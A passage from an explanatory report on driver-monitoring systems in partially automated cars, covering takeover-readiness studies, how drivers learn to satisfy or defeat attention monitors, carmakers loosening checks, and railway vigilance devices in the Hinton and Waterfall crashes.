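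UNECE also tries to reduce the time the driver needs to take over. When the car issues a takeover request, it must suspend anything unrelated to driving on its built-in displays, though it can't stop the driver from reading a printed book. It must also control equipment such as the wipers, demister and lights so that the driver can resume driving at any time.

A different definition treats availability as an amount of time. Marberger, Mielenz and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and applying the concept of Driver availability in automated driving*, proposed a subtraction:

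*availability = time available − time the driver needs for a safe takeover.*

In the lane-closure example, 12.9 seconds are available. A driver who needs 8 seconds to put down a book, look up and start braking has 4.9 seconds to spare. If a lorry hides the cones at first, only 6.5 seconds are available, and the same driver is 1.5 seconds short. The driver's state is the same in both cases, so a monitor that observes only the driver cannot calculate availability. It also needs an estimate of how much warning the driver will get, which a Level 2 car may be unable to make.

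Subtracting the time a driver needs from the time available is closer to what the safety proof requires than a blink count is, but it assumes that the driver starts to respond at once. A driver who needs 2 seconds and has 11 appears to have 9 to spare, but can lose all 9 by waiting to see whether the car will react.

### Eyes on the threat, hands on the wheel

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) found drivers who waited in this way. On a Swedish test track, 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing automated driving, each spent half an hour in a Volvo XC90 that steered itself very reliably behind a robot-controlled lead car at up to 70 km/h. The lead car then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, and the driver had about three seconds before reaching it. The obstacle had also been briefly visible several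 seconds earlier, as the cars came out of a curve.

The preparation and the reminders differed between the three experiments:

| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Short instruction to supervise | None | The car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered, only 1 of them before it braked |
| 2 | 16 | Written manual describing the car's limits | To watch the road | 5 hit the obstacle |
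| 3, first half | 30 | Half an hour of training | To watch the road | 7 hit the obstacle |
| 3, second half | 30 | Half an hour of training | To watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 hit the obstacle |

In the first experiment, drivers got no reminders to supervise the car. Eleven of the 30 looked away or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. After the car had stopped, this driver was asked to brake but pressed the accelerator.

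The reminders worked as intended. They began after a driver took one long glance away or spent a period mostly looking elsewhere, much like those in the better camera systems on the market. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than 8 seconds. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders looked at the road 93% of the time on average, compared with 76% in the first experiment.

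In the second and third experiments, where the car neither braked nor gave a warning, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. The training in the third experiment explicitly told drivers that the car did not detect objects on the road. Of the nine who crashed after being told to hold the wheel, seven already had their hands on it 15 seconds before the collision.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectation, after 30 minutes of faultless driving, that the car would deal with the obstacle. One driver who crashed recalled, "I thought that the car would brake or stop, thus I did not act." Across the two experiments, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act.

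Seeing the car make a mistake did not reliably correct this expectation. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag.

The 28% figure is not an estimate for public roads, because the test had no other traffic and a safety driver and a test leader sat in the back. Some of those who crashed said afterwards that hitting the target in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous, and two in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. Drivers who knowingly let a test car hit a rubbish bag might well brake for a real car.

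In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced away from the obstacle at least once in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided it. Some of the drivers who crashed may therefore have lost time by looking away.

These points reduce the number of clear counterexamples, but they do not explain drivers who watched the obstacle, held the wheel and waited. Condition 1 requires that a "ready" verdict imply a ready driver, and a few such cases are enough to violate it for any monitor that checks only eyes and hands. The Autopilot crashes in which the car had detected hands on the wheel and the driver took no evasive action fit the same explanation, although distraction could also have caused them.

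*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, also found a delay between seeing and acting. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with automation than when driving manually, and came closer in time to a collision. Automation significantly affected when they first looked at a hazard in only one type of event, and the researchers suspect that result was due to chance.

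### Whether holding the wheel helps

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) went back to the video and car signals recorded for the same 76 drivers and timed when each driver first seemed surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. The median times below are in seconds before the car reached the obstacle, so a larger number means an earlier response.

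| Group | First sign of surprise | Start of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Told to hold the wheel | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| Free to let go | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Low trust in the car | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| High trust in the car | 7.6 | 1.1 |

The first two rows compare the halves of the third experiment. Holding the wheel did not significantly change either time, even though those drivers did not have to reach for it. The other two rows cover everyone except four drivers with middling trust. High-trust drivers showed surprise about as early as low-trust drivers, so they had noticed that something was wrong, but they left it to the car for longer and steered 0.8 seconds later. At 70 km/h, a car travels 16 metres in that time.

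Pipkorn and colleagues offer an explanation based on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and responds to the errors. An obstacle ahead grows larger in the driver's view as the car approaches. A driver who expects the car to brake accepts more of this growth before acting than one who expects to do the braking. By the time of the collision, none of the drivers who crashed had braked, about half had not begun to steer, and about a third had still not touched the wheel.

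The high-trust group included all 21 drivers who crashed and 25 who avoided the obstacle. None of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed. High trust would have been a useful warning sign, though with more than one false alarm for each correct warning. But a car has no sensor for trust, and the drivers rated their trust after the event, when they already knew whether they had crashed. Pipkorn and colleagues also caution against treating trust as the proven cause.

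The finding about hands is also uncertain, because each group had only 30 drivers. Even with nine crashes against seven, a hands-on rule could still prevent a fair number of crashes, since a rough 95% interval runs from 16 percentage points fewer crashes to 29 points more. The result also applies to only one kind of hazard, an obstacle straight ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues think that holding the wheel might help when the car steers the wrong way, since the driver could counter the movement by reflex. They cite a 2017 study by Llaneras and colleagues, in which drivers who ignored visual reminders and then had to hold the wheel dealt better with a car drifting out of its lane.

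### Earlier signs

The drivers who crashed may have looked much like the others in the final seconds, but the preceding half-hour gave some indication of who they would be. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed the complete drives of 54 participants and found three patterns that went with a higher risk of crashing:

- The driver looked at the road ahead relatively little.
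- The driver's gaze stayed unusually concentrated on the centre of the road.
- The driver was slow to look back at the road after a reminder.

Low attention to the road was the most common pattern, found in 70% of the drivers who crashed. The second pattern was the opposite, and a simple gaze timer would miss it. Such a timer gives a better score for more time looking at the road, so a driver who stares straight ahead without checking anything else gets a perfect result. To catch both kinds of driver, a monitor needs an upper as well as a lower limit on time spent looking at the road, or a measure of how the gaze moves.

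In the third pattern, unlike the others, the car prompts the driver and measures how long they take to respond. This gives a little evidence of what the driver would do if needed.

Tivesten and colleagues combined measures of all three patterns in an algorithm that was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed. They suggest running it in real time in cars with eye trackers, so that the car can reduce or switch off the assistance when a driver is not engaged enough. This is the best evidence that some drivers who appear attentive show detectable signs that they are not ready to respond. But no more than 21 drivers crashed in the experiments that supplied the data, and all of them faced the same manoeuvre on the same track. With so few crashes, an algorithm can fit the habits of particular people, so it needs testing on new drivers and other hazards. It also needs half an hour of data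 on each driver's habits, which is not available if the driver meets an obstacle five minutes into a journey.

### Estimating readiness itself

Another approach is to train a system to estimate readiness from many signals at once. Each training example pairs a recording of a driver with a label for how ready that driver was. The label has to be a proxy for readiness, and researchers have chosen different proxies.

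In *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness*, Deo and Trivedi (2018) recorded drivers in a conditionally automated car on Californian freeways and asked several observers to watch the recordings and rate each driver's apparent readiness to take over. They turned the ratings into an Observable Readiness Index and trained a neural network to estimate it from the driver's gaze, hands, posture and feet. The network's average error was 0.45 points on a five-point scale.

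The drives were real, which is a strength, and the observers' ratings were highly consistent. But observers can agree with each other and still be wrong about the driver. The index is limited to what they can see, so the word "observable" in its name is accurate. Observers would presumably give a high rating to a Volvo driver with eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, whether or not the driver was ready to act, and a network trained on such ratings learns to do the same.

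Other researchers have judged readiness by performance. Braunagel and colleagues labelled it high or low according to how people drove after the takeover. *Evaluating Driver Readiness in Conditionally Automated Vehicles from Eye-Tracking Data* (2024) reports that their system reached 79% accuracy with 81 participants in a simulator. Such labels can identify drivers who look ready and then perform badly, but they exist only for drivers who have had to take over.

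*DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2020) went further by predicting three aspects of a takeover. Participants used a phone, read, solved arithmetic problems or talked while a simulated car drove itself, and occasionally had to take over by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel. A neural network used the ten seconds of data before each event to predict what the participant would do. Its inputs included eye movements, heart rate, sweating, the participant's current activity, the car's motion and answers to a stress questionnaire.

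| Prediction | How the researchers labelled it | DeepTake's accuracy | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Whether the participant pressed the buttons before reaching the incident | 96% | 92% |
| Time | Under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, or longer | 93% | 73% |
| Quality | Whether the car moved sideways by less than one lane width, by one to two (the best result), or by more | 83% | 82% |

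DeepTake improved most on the alternatives in predicting takeover time. The proof also depends on takeover quality, which DeepTake predicted only one point better than the best alternative did. A good prediction of time does not make up for this, because Pakdamanian and colleagues found no significant relation in the same experiment between how quickly participants took over and how far the car then moved sideways.

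### From a simulator to rare events

DeepTake's accuracy was measured on a small and unusual sample. Its data set of about 2 million observations comes from 17 people aged 18 to 30, each with 45 events. The simulator consisted of a 30-inch monitor and a gaming steering wheel, and the road had no surrounding traffic. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a sensor for pulse and sweat, which few drivers would wear on a commute. Pakdamanian and colleagues acknowledge that the simple set-up may have influenced how people behaved and that the results could differ in other scenarios.

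The frequency of the events is a deeper problem. Each participant faced 45 of them in about an hour, so they could expect another soon. In 18 of the 45, the alarm was false, and in 9 a hazard appeared without an alarm. The researchers included these errors to stop participants from trusting the system too much. That was sensible for their experiment, but it suppressed the condition that Victor and colleagues held responsible for the crashes in their own study. A network trained on people whose car makes a mistake every few minutes can't learn to recognise a driver lulled by half an hour of perfect automation.

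High accuracy can also mislead when failures are rare. Suppose that 1 takeover request in 1,000 reaches a driver who will not respond, and that a predictor is right 96% of the time about both kinds of driver. Out of 100,000 requests, it correctly flags 96 of the 100 drivers who will not respond and wrongly flags 3,996 who will, so only about 2% of its warnings are correct. A program that always predicted a response would be right 99.9% of the time but would never flag a driver who will not respond. Pakdamanian and colleagues also balanced their data with artificial examples of the less common outcomes. This is a standard way to help a network learn them, but it leaves open how the network performs at the rates found on real roads.

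Road testing would answer some of these questions, but slowly. At the invented rate above, researchers would have to record 100,000 takeover requests to observe 100 drivers who do not respond. They cannot ethically speed this up by staging dangerous failures in traffic. *Evaluating Driver Readiness in Conditionally Automated Vehicles from Eye-Tracking Data* identifies two related obstacles: the lack of comprehensive recordings of natural driving in conditionally automated cars, and the difficulty of defining an objective label for readiness.

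Formal methods can check part of such a predictor. Pakdamanian and colleagues analysed DeepTake with Marabou, a tool that proves properties of neural networks, to find regions of the input data in which the network behaves as expected. They planned to connect the results to a safety controller. Such a proof can rule out, for example, a prediction that flips because of a tiny change in pulse, but it cannot rule out a prediction that is wrong about the driver.

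### Drivers lost in thought

Mind-wandering is also hard to label. A driver planning a difficult conversation may face the road with open eyes and hands on the wheel, and only the driver knows where their attention is. Researchers therefore usually interrupt people at intervals to ask what they were thinking about, or have them report when they notice their thoughts have drifted. Interrupting people ends the episode researchers want to study, and people often don't notice an episode until it is over.

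A narrowed gaze is a plausible sign that a driver's mind is busy elsewhere, and it resembles the concentrated gaze that Tivesten and colleagues linked to crashing. But drivers also look straight ahead on an empty motorway because there is little else to look at. A monitor that warned drivers whenever their gaze narrowed would raise many false alarms.

Better cameras can still reduce the number of unready drivers whom a car classifies as ready. They can recognise a phone held in front of the windscreen, or track eyes behind glasses that defeat a cheaper system. In the Volvo experiments, however, a camera that measured gaze perfectly would have shown that a driver was looking at the obstacle, but not that the driver expected the car to brake. Part of the evidence for that expectation was in the previous half-hour of driving, and a driver who glanced normally and responded promptly to reminders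 may have shown no visible evidence of it.

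## How drivers adapt to monitoring and defeat it

After a month with a driver monitor, people know how long it waits before warning them and what makes it stop. Test drivers usually have no such experience. The safety argument needs the monitor to keep working after drivers have reacted to it (condition 4), and they may react in several ways:

- They learn to satisfy the monitor. They find out, often without meaning to, what resets the timer, and do little more than that.
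- They switch it off, as the law often allows. EU drivers, for example, can silence the distraction warning. The car's software at least registers that nothing is checking the driver.
- They defeat it, by deliberately making it report a fit, attentive driver when there is none. The car then acts on a false "ready" verdict.

### A month with Autopilot

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) is a study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and MIT's AgeLab. It followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month while cameras recorded their face, their hands, the car's display and the road. Together they drove 12,161 miles (about 19,600 km) with Autopilot on. At the time, Autopilot checked drivers only through steering torque, not the cabin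 camera.

When the sensor detected no torque for a while, the central screen silently showed a grey icon of two hands, a written message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, the car added tones. At the last stage, it sounded a continuous alarm, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The driver could end the alerts by nudging the steering wheel or turning a scroll wheel on it.

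The drivers triggered 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent first stage, and 16 ended in a lockout.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Average length of a first-stage alert | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |
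| Alerts that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Drivers therefore got more alerts as the month went on, but let fewer of them escalate.

### Quicker responses or shorter ones

One explanation is that the alerts worked. The rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%, lockouts became rare, and drivers ended first-stage alerts about 0.4 seconds sooner. A driver who responds to a silent alert within about three seconds is also probably awake and close to the controls.

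The other explanation is that drivers learned to do the minimum needed to reset the timer. Mueller and colleagues examined behaviour during first-stage alerts and in the ten seconds before and after them. The share of this time that drivers spent with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1, and the share spent on activities such as using a phone or eating was 9 points higher. Drivers were no quicker to put a hand back on the wheel, but they let go again about a second sooner once the alert had stopped. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, blames what drivers learn from the system, saying they will nudge the wheel if they are taught that this counts as paying attention.

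Drivers may have learned this partly from false alarms. In week 1, most alerts went to drivers who were already touching the wheel but not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Holding the wheel had not prevented the alert and a nudge ended it, so they had little reason to keep holding it. If the alerts the researchers could classify are typical, alerts that began with both hands off the wheel rose from roughly 53 to 190 per 1,000 miles. The 26% rise in first-stage alerts greatly understates this change.

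The evidence on gaze is less clear. Around first-stage alerts, drivers spent 9 percentage points more time looking down or over their shoulder in week 4, but 8 points less time looking at the central screen, so the time they spent looking at the road seems to have changed little. The alerts distracted drivers, who looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage alert and only 56% during it. Many looked at the screen showing the alert.

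Both explanations may be partly right, since a driver can respond reliably to alerts and still use the time between them for something else. The analysis covered only the seconds around alerts, so it cannot show how attentive drivers were over whole trips. Gaze could not be classified in about a third of the first-stage alerts. Twelve of the 14 participants were men, and all 14 were new to both the car and Autopilot. The study had no comparison group without alerts, so some of the change may come from general familiarity with the car.

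### Eating with a hand on the wheel

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a second IIHS and MIT study, compared assisted with unassisted driving. Each of its 29 participants borrowed a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, also used a torque sensor. The analysis covered 8,619.5 miles (about 13,900 km) on motorway-type roads, most of it driven without assistance.

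Volvo's software changed twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before the changes. Group B had steering assistance that stayed active on more stretches of road, and group C also had more urgent hands-on warnings. The table shows the share of driving time each group spent on tasks needing both eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

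| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Unassisted, weeks 1–2 | Unassisted, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

At first, Groups A and B did fewer of these tasks with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the second half of the month they did more with it. Group C spent about a third of its Pilot Assist time on them throughout, even though its car gave the most urgent warnings. This doesn't show that the new warnings failed, because the researchers also recruited and trained this group differently, and it spent more than twice as many hours on these roads as either of the other groups.

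Group B shows how little a hand sensor can detect. Its drivers complied almost perfectly with the hands-on rule, keeping a hand on the wheel for at least 99.9% of their time with Pilot Assist. In weeks 3 and 4, they also spent 24% of their time with Pilot Assist eating, grooming or handling objects. The monitor did not check for these activities, so the drivers did not need to defeat it.

But these percentages come from very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the second half of the month, so 24% is less than nine minutes, and one driver eating a single meal could account for much of it. Group A used it for one hour in the same period, and its overall increase was not statistically significant. Reagan and colleagues say it remains unclear whether partial automation makes people safer. It may make eating while driving less dangerous, but drivers may also eat more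 often when they use it.

### Prompts that change where drivers look

Drivers learn to do what the monitor rewards, and a camera-based monitor can reward looking at the road. In the Volvo test-track experiments described earlier, drivers who received gaze-based reminders looked at the road more than drivers who did not, although the conditions also differed in other ways.

Some evidence from real roads supports this. The German carmakers' association, VDA, reports that drivers using hands-free Level 2 systems looked at the road at least as much as drivers using hands-on systems, and took no longer to intervene when the system reached its limits. VDA argues that gaze monitoring can make up for the physical disadvantage of driving hands-free. Its members sell such systems, but the result is consistent with the test-track findings on gaze.

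*Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) reports a longer trial in which drivers remained highly responsive to attention reminders. Over 14 months, 27 drivers covered 354,768 miles with a Level 2 system that gave escalating alerts. They averaged about 13,100 miles each with the system on, roughly 15 times as many as the Tesla drivers. This is good evidence that people do not simply start to ignore reminders, but the Tesla drivers also responded well even as they took their hands off the wheel more often.

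Reminders do not get every driver to pay attention again. Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) tested ways of bringing drivers' attention back in *Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving*. Mueller and colleagues cite the study as evidence that some people on closed tracks stay disengaged long enough to trigger last-resort measures.

The form of the signal matters too. In experiments for NHTSA on handing control back to drivers, the most effective methods included a non-visual component. Tesla's first-stage alert was only visual, so a driver looking at a phone could easily miss it.

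Gaze monitors also have a minimum requirement that drivers can learn. In the San Antonio crash, very short looks at the windscreen were enough to reset Ford's timer, although nothing indicates that the driver was trying to reset it. A driver who learns to satisfy a monitor that adds up glances over 30 seconds still has to spend most of that time looking at the road, which is at least closer to supervising the car than nudging the wheel is.

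### Switching the warning off

False alarms also give drivers a reason to turn a warning off. In the Tesla study, about half of the first-stage alerts went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel, which works out to one needless alert every six miles.

*Europe Requires Cameras in Cars To Monitor Drivers* (Tuccille, 2026) cites a UK survey of more than 1,500 drivers in which 54% had switched off at least one of five driver-assistance systems. Tuccille, who opposes the EU mandate, writes that drivers do this because they find the warnings intrusive and the systems too sensitive.

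The 54% covers a range of assistance systems and includes both people who switched off a lane warning once and people who do it every morning, so it is not an estimate of how many people drive without a driver monitor. The EU's distraction warning also comes back on at each start, so drivers who don't want it have to switch it off again every time. Some will keep doing so, but others will probably stop.

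Regulators could reduce drivers' incentive to defeat monitoring by setting a numerical limit on false alarms. The EU rules have no such limit for either the drowsiness or the distraction warning.

Switching off a monitor doesn't have to weaken the safety argument, because the car can refuse to start assisted driving. *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (IIHS, 2024), a set of criteria for rating Level 2 systems, applies this principle to other equipment. It says the system should not work when the driver's seat belt is unfastened or when automatic emergency braking is off. If the same rule covered driver monitors, drivers could still switch the monitor off, but they would then have to do the driving themselves.

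### Deliberate defeat

Drivers defeat monitors by imitating a hand on the wheel, by blocking or misleading the camera, or by leaving the driver's seat. Reagan and colleagues cite interviews from 2023 in which Tesla owners described defeating sensors to avoid the alerts, but interviews don't measure how common this is.

Regulators have treated products made to defeat driver monitoring as a safety problem. In June 2018, NHTSA sent a cease-and-desist letter to the seller of a device that silenced Tesla's warnings to keep hands on the wheel. The letter did not address the weakness in torque sensing that the device exploited.

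In April 2021, Consumer Reports staff got a Tesla Model Y to drive on a closed track with nobody in the driver's seat, and the car gave no warning. They did this deliberately, so the demonstration doesn't show how often owners do the same.

Tesla has since added camera monitoring, but reports of sleeping drivers continue. SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* describes a Tesla driver in Ottawa whom police charged in 2026 after an officer reported that his eyes were closed and his hands were off the wheel. The car was using Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, which still requires supervision. In the United States, Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi urged NHTSA to act, citing a news report that had collected 43 videos of Tesla drivers asleep with FSD on.

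When a driver falls asleep while using driver assistance, the driver may have defeated the monitor, but the monitor may also have missed the closed eyes or given a warning that did not wake the driver. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, a Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove through a motorway closure marked with cones and flares in October 2026 and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and the car's data would be needed to establish what the monitor did.

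### Sensitivity with drivers who want to pass

A monitor's measured sensitivity depends on the drivers used to test it. In the EU's spot check for distraction warnings, the test driver looks wherever the testing body asks. In the drowsiness test, participants honestly report how sleepy they feel. Neither test includes drivers who try to look attentive while doing something else.

This is a fair test for accidental lapses, because many drowsy drivers would welcome a warning and most people who glance at a phone for too long are not trying to fool the camera. The results do not apply to a driver who wants to watch a film or sleep on the way home. That driver has the strongest reason to defeat the monitor and is among those who most need it.

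A small number of such drivers can make a large difference. The example used earlier had 1,000 stretches of driving, 50 of them with an unfit or inattentive driver, and a monitor that detected 80% of those. Now suppose that 2% of drivers defeat the monitor completely and are unfit or inattentive half of the time:

1. These drivers account for 20 of the 1,000 stretches and are unfit or inattentive in 10 of them. The monitor detects none of the 10.
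2. Other drivers account for the remaining 40 unfit stretches. The monitor detects 80% of these, or 32, and misses 8.
3. In total, the monitor misses 18 of the 50 and detects 32, so its sensitivity is 64%.

If every stretch has a lane closure and the car responds perfectly to every alarm, there are now 18 collisions instead of 10, even though the sensor is as good as before and 98% of drivers behave as they did in the test.

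The figures are invented, but misuse can be just as concentrated in practice. One of the 14 Tesla drivers accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. A test with ten or twenty volunteers could easily include no such driver, or include one and give a misleading average.

Testers could give participants a reason to look away from the road. NC State's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* (2025) describes a simulator study of whether spoken questions would keep drivers engaged, which offered 24 participants cash for solving anagrams on their phones while driving. A test of a driver monitor could similarly pay people for every minute they spent on the phone without setting off an alarm. This would better show how the monitor performs with someone who wants to beat it.

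### Making defeat harder

Reagan and colleagues suggest monitoring both eyes and hands. A camera might have caught the group B drivers who ate with a hand on the wheel, and a hand sensor still works when the camera is covered. Suppose each sensor misses 20% of inattentive drivers and wrongly flags 10% of attentive ones, and that their errors are independent. A system that raises the alarm when either sensor flags the driver would miss only 4% of inattentive drivers (0.2 × 0.2). But it would wrongly flag 19% of attentive ones, which gives more people a reason to switch it off.

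The 4% also depends on the two sensors' errors being independent. That is plausible for accidental errors, since glare on the camera is unrelated to how someone holds the wheel. But a driver who sets out to defeat the monitor will deal with both sensors, so the second one helps only to the extent that it makes the monitor harder to defeat. It may still be worth having, since each extra step will deter some people.

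Tamper detection is meant to catch attempts to defeat the monitoring. A covered camera is relatively easy to detect because there is no face in the image. A misleading image is harder because the software has to recognise that a plausible face does not show the driver's real state. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has approved a Tesla update with extra measures against misuse. RDW tested the update on a track and on public roads and reported no negative consequences, but it did not disclose the measures. Keeping them secret makes them harder to get around, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking how well they work.

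Some direct evidence on lockouts comes from the Tesla study, where they fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and the driver who had 12 lockouts became quicker to respond over time. Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts deter excessive misuse. Their data are consistent with this, but every driver in the study faced the threat of a lockout, and one driver accounted for most of the lockouts. Three drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on during the trip in which they were locked out, two of them within two seconds, so they may not have understood that they had lost access.

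A lockout also depends on the monitor that triggers it, so a driver who had successfully imitated a hand on the wheel would have received no alerts and no lockout. In eight of the nine lockouts where the researchers could see the driver's hands, the driver had at least one on the wheel when the alerts began. These drivers then failed to satisfy a series of increasingly urgent alerts, so they were not supervising well.

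IIHS ratings put commercial pressure on carmakers to improve all these safeguards. In March 2024, the institute rated Tesla's and Volvo's systems "poor", as Quartz reported.

Liability works differently because the car does not have to detect anything at the time. The Ottawa driver faced a charge of 490 Canadian dollars. Such penalties may deter some people, but the number of drivers caught does not show how many others were deterred. Carmakers face much larger sums. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Tells Tesla Owners To Text And Drive* (2025) notes that a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $242.6 million over a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019. A verdict of that size gives a carmaker a reason to monitor drivers more strictly, but Tesla later loosened its monitoring.

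### When the carmaker loosens the check

A carmaker can weaken a monitor even if no driver tries to get around it. In the United States, Tesla has let FSD drivers keep their hands off the wheel at any speed since it switched to camera monitoring in 2024, according to UA.News. Camera monitoring is arguably better suited to supervision than the check it replaced, but later changes loosened the camera check too.

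In November 2025, Tesla chief executive Elon Musk told shareholders that the company would effectively let drivers text while using FSD within a month or two. On 4 December, an owner who had looked at a phone without getting a warning asked whether texting was now possible. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Texting while driving remained illegal in 49 states. According to SlashGear, Musk later said that another update, version 14.3.3, would make FSD "nag" drivers less.

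Fewer warnings may be justified, because drivers are more likely to tolerate a monitor that rarely interrupts them without cause, and a long glance is less dangerous on an empty road than in heavy traffic. Euro NCAP accepts a version of this argument by letting carmakers delay some distraction warnings during assisted driving.

Typing a message takes much longer than the few seconds Euro NCAP allows. Using the surrounding traffic to decide when the driver may look away is also a problem, because the car can assess that traffic only through its own sensors and software. If they miss a stopped lorry, the car may treat the road as clear and allow the driver to look at a phone just when the driver most needs to intervene.

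As part of an investigation into FSD crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain Musk's post about texting. The agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026, and it covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Digital Trends. One question in the investigation is whether FSD detects when glare or dust has reduced what its cameras can see.

The update that RDW approved instead makes monitoring stricter. It warns drivers earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, where such speeds are legal. It also counts distraction during a manoeuvre as a full violation. Ten other countries have recognised the Dutch approval, so Tesla sells much the same Level 2 system with a stricter monitor in parts of Europe than in the United States.

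A measured sensitivity applies to one version of the software in one market. During Mueller and colleagues' study, the cars went through 12 versions of Tesla's software. Engineers who use a measured sensitivity in a safety argument would have to check after each update whether the monitor's thresholds and waiting times have changed, and repeat the measurement if they have.

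## Vigilance devices for train drivers, ship officers, pilots and test drivers

Railways were checking that drivers were still conscious long before cars had driver-monitoring cameras. Their devices, and similar ones on ships, have been used daily for decades and have failed in some accidents. Any comparison with cars also has to include what happens after a failed check, because a train can brake and stay on its track, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying.

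### From the pedal to the button

A dead-man's control is a pedal or handle that the train driver must hold in position while the train is moving. If the driver collapses and lets go, the train brakes by itself, usually after a short alarm.

A dead man's pedal detects only its release, so it does not respond if an unconscious driver or a heavy object keeps it pressed. Railways therefore added the vigilance device, which requires a repeated action that a weight cannot perform. After a set time, a light or buzzer prompts the driver to press a button, and the train brakes if the driver does not respond. In many designs, moving the throttle or brake also restarts the timer.

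A vigilance device reacts to an unconscious driver only after a delay. Suppose it prompts the driver every 60 seconds and allows 10 seconds for a response. A driver who loses consciousness just after pressing the button will have been unconscious for 70 seconds when the brakes come on. At 117 km/h, the train covers almost 2.3 km in that time. This may be good enough on a long stretch of clear track, but not if there is a sharp curve one kilometre ahead.

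The same device would be far too slow for the lane closure, where the car has to start braking 12.9 seconds after it detects the cones. Even if the driver had only three seconds to respond, the car would have to prompt the driver about every 10 seconds, or 360 times an hour, which few people would tolerate.

### Hinton, 1986

On 8 February 1986, a Canadian National freight train ran past a stop signal near Hinton, Alberta, and hit a passenger train head-on. The collision killed 23 people, including the engineer and brakeman in the freight train's lead locomotive. They had not slowed down at a warning signal 4.1 km earlier, and they passed the stop signal at 95 km/h.

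A public inquiry led by Justice René Foisy could not establish why. The engineer was in very poor health, and the inquiry thought he might have fallen asleep or had a heart attack or stroke. It found no explanation for the brakeman's failure to act.

The lead locomotive had a dead-man's pedal. Many engineers found the pedal tiresome to hold down, so they put a weight on it, often a worn-out brake shoe. Some car drivers now hang weights on steering wheels in a similar way. The inquiry could not tell whether this crew had weighted the pedal, because the collision destroyed the locomotive.

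The train's second locomotive had a better device, a "reset safety control", which required the crew to take an action, such as pressing a button, at regular intervals. But only the lead locomotive's controls mattered, and the second locomotive wasn't put in front because it lacked the more comfortable cab that management and the union both preferred in a lead locomotive.

At 95 km/h, the train needed about 2 minutes 37 seconds to get from the warning signal to the stop signal. A device that prompted the engineer once a minute would have done so at least twice in that time. Nobody knows when the engineer stopped responding, so nobody knows whether the device would have stopped the 11,600-tonne train before the junction.

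The conductor, at the back of the train, could also have stopped it with an emergency brake, which the rules required him to use if he lost contact with the front. He testified that his radio calls had not got through, but that he never felt the train was out of control. The inquiry criticised a "railroader culture" that valued loyalty and productivity above safety, and blamed no single person.

### Waterfall, 2003

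On 31 January 2003, a dead-man's control failed to stop a passenger train at Waterfall, south of Sydney, after the driver had a heart attack and lost consciousness. There was no sign that the driver had tried to defeat the control. The train derailed at about 117 km/h on a curve with a 60 km/h limit. Seven people died, including the driver, and 40 were injured.

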